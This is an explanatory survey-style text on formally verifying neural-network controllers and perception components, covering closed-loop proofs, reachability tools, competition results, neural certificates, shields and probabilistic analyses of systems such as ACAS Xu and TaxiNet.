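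The organisers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample now proves competing "unsat" answers wrong only if it violates the property exactly in a fixed reference environment. If its output misses the violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the answer no longer counts against competitors. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because rounding can still change the classification of inputs very close to the boundary. A later section explains how rounding can produce wrong proofs.

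"Incorrect" results also include reported violations without a valid counterexample, as well as false proofs. Agate, an early-stage tool by David Shriver, had 955 incorrect results in 2026, and he attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. An engineer would notice such an error on running the network. A false "unsat" is more dangerous because it gives the engineer nothing to run, so the organisers want to require a written proof with every "unsat" answer in the longer term.

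## Can a system be verified over time when a network controls it?

A network that controls something makes one decision after another, and each decision changes the next input. A proof that a network advises an aircraft to turn when an intruder is straight ahead covers only one of these decisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that such a proof does not show that the aircraft stay apart. That also depends on how the aircraft responds to the advice and whether the network changes its advice a few seconds later.

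The specification also changes. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) explain in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that a specification for a network alone usually restricts the network's outputs, while one for a controlled system usually restricts the states of the plant (whatever the controller acts on).

The small network from the previous section shows the difference. It computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, and for x between −1 and 1 its output provably lies between 0 and 1. Let x be the position of a cart on a rail that runs from −1 to 1. At every step the network reads x, and its output pushes the cart. A free cart moves by the rule

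x' = x + 0.5y,

where x' is the position at the next step. From 0.2 it moves to 0.3, 0.45, 0.675 and 1.0125, so after four steps it has left the rail. Now attach a spring that pulls the cart towards the middle:

x' = 0.5x + 0.5y.

The sprung cart stays where it is if x is positive and moves to 0 if x is negative, so it never leaves the rail. Only the sprung cart is safe, even though both carts have the same network and the same proof about its output.

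### Unrolling the loop

Bounded model checking looks for violations within a fixed number of steps k. The tool makes a copy of the network for each step, uses the plant's rule to connect each copy's output to the next copy's input, and gives the chain to a network verifier. If the free cart starts anywhere between 0 and 0.2, a search to depth three finds no violation and a search to depth four finds the accident. For the sprung cart, none of the searches finds a violation, but a search to depth k can't rule out a violation at step k + 1.

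*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) writes the query as a formula. Slightly simplified, it requires that for all states x₀ to xₖ₋₁ in the permitted ranges,

I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₂, xₖ₋₁) → Q(N(x₀)) ∧ … ∧ Q(N(xₖ₋₁)).

Here I picks out the start states, T the permitted steps, N(x) is the network's output and Q is the condition on it.

The k-induction method extends the result to runs of any length. It keeps the bounded search as its base case and adds a second query, which drops the start condition and uses one more copy of the network. This query checks whether any k consecutive states that satisfy the property are always followed by another that satisfies it. If so, the base case covers the first k states of every run, and the second query extends the proof to each later state in turn. Because the second query also considers states that the system never reaches, a counterexample to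 it may be spurious, and the tool then has to try a larger k.

The method also works for liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For example, to prove that the repaired braking controller from the first section eventually brakes if an obstacle stays in view, a tool looks for long sequences of states in which the obstacle stays in view but the controller does not brake. The longest such sequence has two states, Clear followed by Warn, because Warn always leads to Brake. The proof therefore succeeds at k = 3.

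In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) applied k-induction to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, alternates between bounded searches and induction queries, increasing k until one of them gives an answer or time runs out. Its predecessor, whiRL 1.0, relied on bounded searches, so it could find violations but could prove properties only under strong assumptions, such as every run ending after very few steps.

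One of Amir and colleagues' case studies is Aurora, a network that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It has 48 ReLUs in a single hidden layer and takes 30 inputs, which are three statistics on delays and throughput for each of the last ten rate changes. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative output lowers it. Amir and colleagues let the system start in any state. Because the record of inputs moves forward one rate change at a time, two consecutive records must agree on the nine rate changes they share, which narrows the search considerably.

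With k = 2, whiRL 2.0 proved within seconds that Aurora eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent. Proving that it eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor needed k = 5 and about 4.5 hours. Five copies of the network contain 240 ReLUs, compared with 96 for two copies, so the proof would be expected to take longer. Even 240 is small compared with the numbers in the previous section, and this method could not verify a controller that needed a proof over hundreds of steps.

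The two proofs don't cover how long Aurora may take to react or what it does in the meantime. Earlier work had found that it sometimes lowers the rate in excellent conditions, so Amir and colleagues used a binary search to bound the size of this decrease. They ran a similar search on several copies of Aurora that they had trained on the same data to similar rewards, looking for poor conditions in which a copy fails to lower the rate. In some copies the failure depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements, and in others on their absolute size. The copies behaved differently outside their training data, which their average rewards had not revealed.

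### Invariants and contracts

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every start state and that no step can leave. If it contains no bad state, the system never reaches one, so a proof about single steps covers runs of any length. Finding such an invariant is the hard part, and no algorithm can do it in every case.

For the sprung cart, the obvious candidate for an inductive invariant is the rail itself, [−1, 1]. The proof requires a bound on the network's output over this set. An engineer can state the bound as a contract, with the assumption that x is in [−1, 1] and the guarantee that y is in [0, 1]. The rest of the proof uses only the contract. Since 0.5x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.5y is between 0 and 0.5, x' is between −0.5 and 1. This range is inside [−1, 1], so the rail is an inductive invariant.

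The network's guarantee holds only while the cart is on the rail, and the cart stays on the rail only because of the guarantee. Induction over time keeps this argument from being circular. The cart starts on the rail, so the first output is in [0, 1]. That output keeps the cart on the rail at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

Suppose that the engineer has only the interval bounds from the previous section, which put y in [0, 2]. This weaker contract guarantees only that x' lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the proof fails, although neither the network nor the cart has changed. Extending the set to the right doesn't help. For a set from −1 to b, with b above 1, the interval bounds allow y to be as large as b + 1. The upper bound on x' is then 0.5b + 0.5(b + 1) = b + 0.5, which is outside the set. The proof succeeds with the linear bounds, which showed that y is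 at most 1 on the original rail.

A contract's main advantage is that each side of the proof can use its own tools. A network verifier proves the guarantee without a model of the spring, and the proof about the cart doesn't involve the network's weights. If developers retrain the network, they have to prove the guarantee again but can keep the rest of the proof. But the contract discards information about how y depends on x. At x = −1 it permits y = 0, which would send the cart to −0.5, while the real network outputs 1 and sends it to 0. In a system with tighter margins, the proof could need that information.

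The general method is assume-guarantee reasoning. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) give the simplest rule in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. If component M₁ satisfies property P whenever assumption A holds, and the rest of the system, M₂, guarantees A, then the two together satisfy P. In their example, a car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle assumes that the network has reported "red" and guarantees that the car stops within three seconds. The contract for the network must connect that report to the actual state of the light.

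No one can write that second contract for all images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose to build it from regions. A clustering algorithm groups nearby training inputs that have the same label, and a verifier then tries to prove that the network gives this label throughout the region around each group. They had tried this on ACAS Xu, the aircraft networks, using about 2.7 million inputs with known correct advisories. The verifier proved that the network gives no wrong advisories in 125 regions, and that it avoids particular wrong advisories in another 52. One of these contracts guarantees that the network advises the aircraft to carry on for every scaled input within a distance of 0.28 from a given point.

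The regions leave gaps, and the proof about the whole system holds only while the inputs stay inside the regions. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore call their evidence conditional. They propose guards that check the inputs during operation and trigger a fail-safe action when one falls outside every proved region. The method also can't show how often the fail-safe action would trigger, which would matter to the car's passengers.

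### Following sets of states

Real carts and aircraft move continuously, and differential equations describe their motion. A digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals, say every tenth of a second, and holds its output constant in between. Reachability tools analyze one interval at a time. They begin with a set of starting states, compute a set that contains every output the network can produce from them, and then compute a set that contains every state the plant can reach before the next reading. This last set becomes the starting set for the next interval.

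Because each round starts from the previous enclosure, errors can build up. Suppose the sprung cart starts between −0.1 and 0.1. It never actually goes above 0.1, but a tool that uses plain intervals computes an upper limit of 0.15 after one step, 0.175 after two and 0.1875 after three, approaching 0.2. If the tool splits the start set at 0 and follows each half separately, neither upper limit ever exceeds 0.1. Tools for realistic systems also rely on splitting, sometimes into hundreds of pieces.

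The tool Verisig handles networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Because the sigmoid satisfies the differential equation s' = s(1 − s), Verisig can turn the network and the plant into one hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with discrete switches, and pass it to Flow*, an existing tool for such models. NNV uses the star sets from the previous section. With them it can compute the reachable states exactly for a ReLU network and a plant with linear dynamics, but this takes a lot of computation when the start set is large. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes with polynomial terms and so fit curved sets more closely. It first simulates random runs, and if one violates the specification, it confirms the violation with a rigorous computation, because rounding could have distorted the simulation.

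The yearly competition ARCH-COMP has a category for such systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. Some benchmarks contain several instances with different controllers or start conditions. The tools reported these results:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
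| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The tools did not all attempt the same instances, and the organisers do not intend the results as a ranking. One of CORA's proofs covers a reduced set of starting states. The report's table lists a violation for immrax on a benchmark about controlling a rigid body's orientation, but the text describes a proof.

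In the benchmark closest to the braking vehicle, a network with five layers of 20 neurons has to keep a car at a safe distance when the car ahead suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that it does, and none needed more than 3.2 seconds. The proof covers five seconds of driving, or 50 decisions, and starting speeds that vary by less than 1%. To cover ordinary driving, an engineer would need a great many such proofs, or an invariant.

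A drone with twelve state variables was harder to verify. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone reaches its target height and stays there. CROWN-Reach divided the start set into 1,024 parts and needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved this only for a start set a hundred times narrower in each direction that varies.

The tools also found faulty controllers. Three of them showed that the airplane controller violates its specification. In a benchmark in which a network advises an aircraft to climb or descend, the tools found near-collisions for some of the initial climb rates. The safety proofs for the other climb rates are only partial. The specification requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose at each step, but the tools always took either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

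Two benchmarks remain open. In one, a spacecraft must dock while obeying a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification, since the dynamics and the controller are fairly simple. In the other, a network balances a pole on a cart, making 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA could verify this benchmark only with the set of starting states shrunk to 40% of its width in each direction.

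How a tool models the controller's timing can reverse its verdict. On the single-pendulum benchmark, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the system meets its specification, while immrax found a violation. immrax supports only networks that react continuously, but the benchmark's controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds, so each verdict may be correct for the model used. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) described the same kind of disagreement a year earlier.

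How developers train the network also affects how hard the proof is. A navigation benchmark contains two controllers for the same robot, one trained in the standard way and one trained on whole sets of inputs to make it more robust. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs, while some tools in VNN-COMP handle networks with millions of parameters. The results hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, except that JuliaReach became faster.

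### Collisions despite proved advisories

For the aircraft networks, a proof about decisions can fall well short of a proof of safety. Bak and Tran asked whether the aircraft collide under assumptions that make the system's task easy: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. If the system is unsafe under these assumptions, sensor noise and slow pilots cannot be the cause.

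Their method rounds the state of the two aircraft to a grid before it enters the network. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so the tool can run the network on them without analyzing its layers. It then works backwards from collisions, which Bak and Tran define as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation. For each cell of the grid, the tool computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and keeps only the positions at which the network would have given the advisory that leads there. It repeats this until no positions remain or it reaches a permitted start state, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. If no chain of positions reaches a start state, the rounded system is safe.

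The collisions filled about 1.27 million cells on a coarse grid, and the tool usually found a chain back to a start state in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the runs without rounding, and the aircraft still collided under the original networks. In one run, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, as a property about single advisories would require, but the aircraft is too slow to get away. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turns it back. A third run lasts 159 seconds and goes wrong near the end, when the angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. These are the same direction, but the network receives two very different numbers and switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

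Bak and Tran also obtained a proof, for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. They found another collision at 964 feet per second. The proof applies only to the system with rounding, so it doesn't cover an aircraft that flies without it. Engineers could fix this by building the rounding into the aircraft, which would make control slightly coarser. The method checks the distance only once per second, though Bak and Tran describe how to extend it to the time in between.

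Simulation would have found some of these faults but probably not the most surprising ones. On average, 1.5 million random encounters contained 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. In 150 million simulations with different starting altitudes, the aircraft controlled by the network never collided at a speed above 343 feet per second, far below the 964 that the backward search found. Averages can also hide harm, because a system may prevent many more collisions than it causes and still steer a particular aircraft into danger, as in the run where the network turned the aircraft back. These results come from an early prototype, so they do not show that later versions have the same faults.

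### Certificates that are themselves networks

A network can serve as the proof as well as the thing being verified. An invariant for a complicated system may have a shape no engineer would guess, and a network can represent many shapes.

A barrier function describes an invariant by a formula. It gives every state a number, which is at most 0 for start states and above 0 for bad states. No step may lead from a state whose number is at most 0 to one whose number is above 0. For the sprung cart, |x| − 1 is a barrier function. Subtracting 1 from the small network's output gives this function, so the same network could control the cart and certify its safety.

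A ranking function proves that an event eventually happens. It assigns each state a whole number that falls at every step until the event happens. Since the number cannot fall below zero, the event must happen. With an obstacle in view, the repaired braking controller has rank 2 in Clear, 1 in Warn and 0 in Brake.

In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe and colleagues trained networks as ranking functions for computer hardware. They translated violations of a temporal-logic property into an automaton, a small machine that runs alongside the design. A run violates the property exactly when the automaton can visit certain marked states infinitely often. The ranking function must never rise and must fall at every step out of a marked state, so no run can visit these states infinitely often.

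Training uses random runs of the design. If V is the network's output, the loss for a step out of a marked state is

ReLU(V(next state) − V(current state) + ε),

which is zero only if V falls by at least ε. For other steps the method leaves out ε. Once the total loss is zero, the tool rounds the weights to fixed-point numbers and asks a solver whether any possible step of the design breaks the rule. If the solver finds one, the tool adds it to the training data and tries again. If there is none, the property holds for every run of unlimited length.

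The guarantee depends on the solver's check, not on the training. If the solver is correct, a poor sample of runs cannot produce a false proof, though it may slow the search or leave the question open. Training and checking can be separated this way because checking a certificate requires reasoning about only one step of the system, while finding one requires some idea of how the whole system behaves.

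The first study used 194 tasks from ten hardware designs and allowed five hours for each task. The method completed 180 tasks using networks with hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons. The academic model checkers nuXmv and ABC completed 117 and 57, and the better of two commercial tools completed 156. Training rarely took more than five minutes, and on 97% of the tasks the solver's check took longer than the training. On one design, a display controller, training got stuck on all ten tasks and the method completed none of them.

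Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, combined the invariant and the ranking function in one network. States with an output up to some threshold κ form the invariant, and within it the output serves as the rank. The new method starts without any sample runs and collects only the counterexamples that the solver finds. Instead of gradient descent, it uses a mixed-integer solver to choose the weights. The results on 634 tasks depend strongly on the kind of property:

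| Property | Tasks | Neural certificates | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

The neural certificates solved 554 tasks in total, slightly more than the 540 nuXmv solved. They had a larger advantage in speed on the combined properties, where they were faster than every competitor on 61% of the tasks and at least a hundred times faster on 43%. For pure safety, the older tools remain the better choice. A version without hidden layers, which is hardly a neural network, was enough to solve 48% of all tasks.

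Giacobbe and colleagues describe their designs as textbook-level and caution that the results may not carry over to other systems. None of the designs contains a learned controller. To certify a design that did, the solver would have to reason about the controller and the certificate together, which would bring back the difficulties described in the previous section.

### Shields and fallback controllers

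If the network is too hard to verify, engineers can use a simpler component to keep the system safe. A shield sits between the controller and the plant and changes any action that could take the system outside a proved invariant. Alternatively, a monitor can switch from the network to a simple, verified fallback controller before the situation becomes dangerous.

For the sprung cart, a shield could replace every output below 0 with 0 and every output above 1 with 1. The contract "y in [0, 1]" then holds for any network, and the earlier proof applies whatever the weights are. The shield has only two comparisons, so an engineer can verify it by reading it.

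However, a shield may block good actions. At x = −1, an output of 2 would move the cart safely to 0.5, but the shield reduces the output to 1. A more permissive shield could allow every y between −2 − x and 2 − x, because these are exactly the values that keep x' on the rail. It would interfere less, but it would have to measure x and calculate with the plant's rule at every step. For a drone with twelve state variables, this calculation is no longer a one-line formula, and it has to finish before the next action is due.

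The protection either shield gives depends on how accurate the model of the plant is. If the spring is weaker than the engineers believe and the true rule is x' = 0.6x + 0.5y, a cart at 1 with a permitted output of 1 moves to 1.1. A fallback controller also has to take over early enough. In Bak and Tran's run with the slow aircraft, the turn began as soon as the intruder came into range but was still too late, so a fallback with the same range would need a better manoeuvre. However, the earlier the fallback takes over, the more time the vehicle spends under the simpler and usually less capable controller. Stopping is a possible fallback for a car, though not always a safe one on a motorway, and it is not an option for an aircraft.

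Both designs also require information about the system's current state. A shield that keeps a car away from obstacles needs the distance to the nearest one. If a network estimates that distance from camera images, the shield cannot prevent the car from hitting an obstacle that the network misses.

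## What can be proved when the network interprets camera images?

A safety proof for a vehicle concerns its true position and speed, but a vehicle that steers by camera acts on a network's estimate of them. The proof therefore has to cover both how the camera turns a state of the world into an image and how the network turns that image into an estimate. As the first section explained, nobody can write down which images show a pedestrian. The camera is hardly easier to model, because a car at the same spot on the road produces different images in sunshine, in rain and at dusk.

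Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) survey the ways around this obstacle in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*. They point out that engineers can specify a perception network without mentioning pixels, for example by requiring that the estimated distance from the middle of the lane be within a stated error of the true distance. Such a specification relates the true state s to the estimate ŝ. A network verifier can't prove that this relation holds, because it works on the network alone, and the weights don't determine where the car was when the camera took the picture.

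### A table of errors in place of the camera and the network

One solution is to treat the camera and the network as a single component that makes random errors. Engineers collect images for which they know the true state, run the network on them, and count how often each true state leads to each estimate. The result is a confusion matrix, a table that developers already use to evaluate classifiers. Dividing each count by the total of its row gives a probability:

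α(s, ŝ) = (images of state s that the network reads as ŝ) / (all images of state s).

The size of this table depends on the number of states, not the number of weights, so the method works for networks of any size.

The table and models of the controller and the vehicle together form a Markov chain, a transition system where the probability of each step depends only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM, then computes the probability that the system reaches a bad state. It uses all the transitions instead of sampling runs, so the result is exact for the model, apart from rounding.

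A failure probability calculated as if errors were independent can be far too low if errors tend to repeat. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 5% of frames, and braking fails if it misses the obstacle in three frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of three misses is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. But a miss may have a lasting cause, such as a dark coat in front of a dark hedge. If a detector that misses the obstacle in the first frame always misses it in the next two, the probability of failure is 5%, 400 times higher.

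| Probability of a miss right after a miss | Probability of three misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.0125% |
| 50% | 1.25% |
| 100% (perfectly repeated errors) | 5% |

All three detectors miss 5% of single frames, so they would have the same table of errors. A Markov chain built from that table alone gives the figure in the first row. To do better, engineers would have to add the previous frame's result to the state and measure how often one miss follows another, which requires labelled sequences of images. Mitra and colleagues list perception models that account for such sequences as future work.

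### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

Researchers have studied this method most thoroughly on TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre-line of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a 24-layer network that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre-line and the angle of its heading. The controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre-line, with its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

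Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the position into five ranges of 3.2 metres and the heading into three ranges of about 23 degrees. They wrote simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement, and used 11,108 images from Boeing to estimate the errors. The network put 62% of the positions and 70% of the headings in the right range. The errors in the heading were uneven:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
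|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues say that the network makes no blatant errors about which side of the centre-line the aircraft is on. This is nearly true, since the network confused the sides in 8 of 7,024 off-centre images. However, it read a right heading as a left one in 211 of 1,972 images, an error that can be dangerous.

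The published probabilities let us calculate one route to failure by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre-line, heading straight. The network classifies the position correctly with probability 0.842 and the heading as left with probability 0.304, so the controller turns right. In the model, the aircraft is now right of the centre-line and heading right. The network classifies this position as central with probability 0.339 and the heading as left with probability 0.107. The controller turns right again, which takes the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.93%. All the routes that break the heading limit within two decisions have a combined probability of about 1%. PRISM does the same calculation for longer runs, and needed less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

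These steps are coarse, because a single turn moves the modelled aircraft into the next range of positions and the next range of headings. The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent, an assumption Păsăreanu and colleagues say they made for simplicity. A table for the two values together would be more precise.

### Checks during operation

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, a check that rejects images the network is likely to misread. They derived its rules by running a learning algorithm on a separate set of 5,554 images. The algorithm looked for patterns of activity in the network's last layers that occurred only when the estimated position was wrong by more than 1 metre or the estimated heading by more than 5 degrees. One such pattern occurred in 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them.

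When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82% of the 11,108 images. The network read 66% of the positions and 76% of the headings correctly in the accepted images. It mistook a heading to the right for one to the left in 4.8% of cases, compared with 10.7% without the guard. These changes lower the probability of the route to failure described above from 0.93% to 0.40%.

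The computed probability of an abort is tiny, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the guard rejects each image independently. With a rejection rate of 17.9%, the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. In practice, the ten images would be taken in the same place within a short time, and low sun could cause the guard to reject all of them.

### How certain are the probabilities?

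The entries in the table are estimates from a limited number of images. Suppose the detector in the three-frame example missed 10 obstacles in 200 test images. Its true error rate could plausibly be between about 2.5% and 9%. If errors are independent, the probability of three misses in a row is then between about 0.002% and 0.07%. The upper limit is less than four times the lower limit for a single miss, but nearly 50 times for three in a row. Both limits for three in a row are far below the 5% that would result if every miss were repeated in the next two frames, because the confidence interval does not account for a wrong assumption of independence.

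For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT, which replaces each probability in the Markov chain with an unknown and computes an interval for the final result from the image counts. They calculated intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, and the guard made the intervals narrower. FACT could not go beyond four steps within two hours. Păsăreanu and colleagues also had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 images with a left heading was read as right, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. In a comparison over three steps, leaving out these errors hardly changed the intervals.

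Such an analysis gives a probability of failure that holds only if the test images are independent samples from the same distribution as the images in operation, and this distribution does not change over time. Errors must also depend only on the current state, as the Markov chain assumes. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the conditions on the images and call relaxing them a challenging task for future research.

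Even if all the conditions hold, the analysis proves nothing about any particular image. The network always produces the same estimate for the same image. The 67.5% in the table is the share of images with a straight heading that the network reads correctly. An attacker who controls what the camera sees, for example by painting marks on the taxiway, can choose an image from the remaining 32.5%.

### Bright and dark images

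In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show that a single table for all images can conceal large differences in accuracy. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a table for each. The network read 91% of the headings correctly in the bright images but only 54% in the dark ones. In the dark images, when the aircraft was on the centre-line and heading straight, the network reported a left heading more often than a straight one.

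Watson and colleagues then computed the probability of leaving the taxiway or exceeding the heading limit within 40 steps. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and the results are for the worst starting distribution that meets this condition:

| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
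| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table from all images | 30.7% |

The last row treats the light as if it were sampled again at every step, which doesn't happen on a real taxiway. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. With separate tables, an engineer can see that the main problem is the light, and could restrict the system to bright conditions until someone retrains the network.

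If nobody knows in which order bright and dark stretches will come, the method can still provide an upper bound. Suppose that every stretch of 20 steps has a probability of failure of at most ε, provided the aircraft's possible positions meet some condition at the start, and that they meet this condition again at the end if nothing went wrong. Then the probability of failure over k stretches is at most

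1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The condition works like an inductive invariant from the previous section, except that it applies to probabilities. For bright stretches alone, Watson and colleagues could use an ε of 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, they needed an ε of 0.306, which raises the bound to 97%, too weak to be useful.

Watson and colleagues caution readers to take their high error probabilities "with a grain of salt", since their models are rough abstractions of the real systems. Comparisons between conditions are more informative. In their simulation of a model race car that senses the track with a laser, the worst-case probability of failure was 34% for four left turns in a row, 7% for four right turns and zero for four straight segments, so the developers would know to work on left turns first.

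Distance can matter as much as light for object detectors. Mitra and colleagues describe work that uses a separate table for each range of distances between a car and the pedestrian it is approaching. This is more realistic than a single error rate if the detector recognises near pedestrians more reliably than distant ones.

### What the network has to get right

Engineers can also leave the network out of the analysis and calculate which estimates the rest of the system can tolerate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this with an algorithm that computes the weakest assumption, a condition on the network's behaviour that rules out every sequence of estimates that could lead to an accident, and no others. The whole system is safe exactly when the network satisfies this condition. In the three-frame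 example, the weakest assumption is that the detector never misses an obstacle three times in a row.

The algorithm starts from the models of the controller and the aircraft and lets the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong. It finds all the sequences of true states and estimates that end in an error, then works backwards from the errors. If the aircraft's movement will cause an error whatever the network reports next, the algorithm counts that earlier state as an error too. The sequences that remain make up the assumption. For TaxiNet with three ranges of positions, the controller and the aircraft together have 99 states, and the assumption has 7. With 101 ranges, they have 92,709 states, and the algorithm produced an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds.

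The algorithm also produces simple requirements for individual images. If the aircraft is right of the centre-line and heading right, the network is allowed to report that it is central and heading right, right and heading straight, or right and heading right. Two of these estimates are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, which is the safe action. Developers can test the network against this requirement instead of requiring the exact state, and ignore harmless errors. According to the study, the industrial partner uses such requirements to work out what the network has to do.

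Păsăreanu and colleagues do not prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, and they consider such a proof infeasible because it would need a model of the camera and the environment. They suggest using a monitor to enforce the assumption during operation instead. But like the shields in the previous section, a monitor receives only the network's estimates, so in the braking example it could not distinguish three misses from an empty road. To be safe, it would have to stop the car after three reports of "nothing" in a row, which would make the car useless.

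TaxiNet can run with a monitor of this kind, but the monitor is strict. If the first estimate makes the controller turn right, the monitor aborts unless the next estimate makes it turn left. PRISM confirmed that the model with the monitor never violates the two safety properties, however wrong the estimates are. This guarantee assumes that the models of the controller and the aircraft are correct and that aborting is itself safe. But the aircraft may rarely finish its journey. The probability of an abort approached 1 over longer runs, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

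Perception contracts are a compromise between a table of errors and the weakest assumption. For each true state, a contract gives a set of estimates that the network may produce. Mitra and colleagues describe methods that choose these sets so that the whole system is provably safe and the sets contain as many of the estimates observed in test data as possible. The permitted error can vary with the state, so a contract could allow a large error when an aircraft is far from the runway and only a small one just before landing. If the data don't fit any safe contract, the engineers can narrow the operating conditions and try again. Researchers have used this procedure to find ranges of daylight and sun angles in which an automated landing system is safe. The proof of safety is rigorous, but it assumes that the network's estimates stay within the contract, and only the test data support that assumption.

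Conformal prediction is another way to be conservative. It uses labelled examples to surround each estimate with a region that contains the true state with a chosen probability. The controller must then be safe for every state in the region. Mitra and colleagues mention a study that used this method to guarantee safety for a simulated race car with a noisy laser sensor, but only with a probability of 75%.

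### Modelling where the images come from

To prove something about the network itself, engineers need a model of the camera, which some build from geometry. A pinhole camera projects each point of a scene onto the image along a straight line, so if the scene consists of triangles with known positions, a formula gives the image for every position of the vehicle. Mitra and colleagues describe a verifier that divides the vehicle's possible positions into regions within which the camera records exactly the same image. The verifier runs the network once for each region and then traces the vehicle's motion from there.

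The analysis covers every position in the modelled scene, but the number of regions can be enormous. It took about an hour for the largest scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges. A later version that handles sets of similar images together is much faster. But a real street has far more than 800 edges, as well as shadows, reflections and rain. A proof for one scene also does not carry over to the next.

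Other researchers train a generative network to produce plausible camera images from the aircraft's state and a few numbers that represent other variations. Connecting it to the network under test gives one large network with only a few inputs. Verifiers can cover the ranges of these inputs by splitting them, as they did with the image generators in VNN-COMP. Sydney Katz and colleagues used this method for an aircraft taxiing system and fed the result into existing tools for closed loops.

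The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it leaves out wet taxiways if the generator never produces them. Katz and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the range of plausible images their generator captures. The estimate comes from a sample of real images, so a proof that appears to cover every image still depends on that sample.

### Designing a controller around the errors

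Engineers can also use the table of errors to design the controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeepDECS, which runs quick checks on each of the network's predictions. One check requires the network's confidence, after a correction that makes it match observed accuracy, to be at least 0.8. Another tests whether the prediction is locally robust. With these two checks, the method estimates a separate table of errors for each of the four possible combinations of results. It inserts these tables into a Markov model that engineers wrote as if perception were perfect. It then searches for controllers that meet the requirements, where each controller specifies how to respond to each prediction and combination of check results.

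The main example is a robot that travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving object. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go on or wait. This network takes five numbers describing the other object's position and movement, not camera images, but the method needs only the tables and works for other classifiers too. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of completing its journey without a collision. Among the controllers that achieve this, the method keeps those for which no alternative is both safer and faster.

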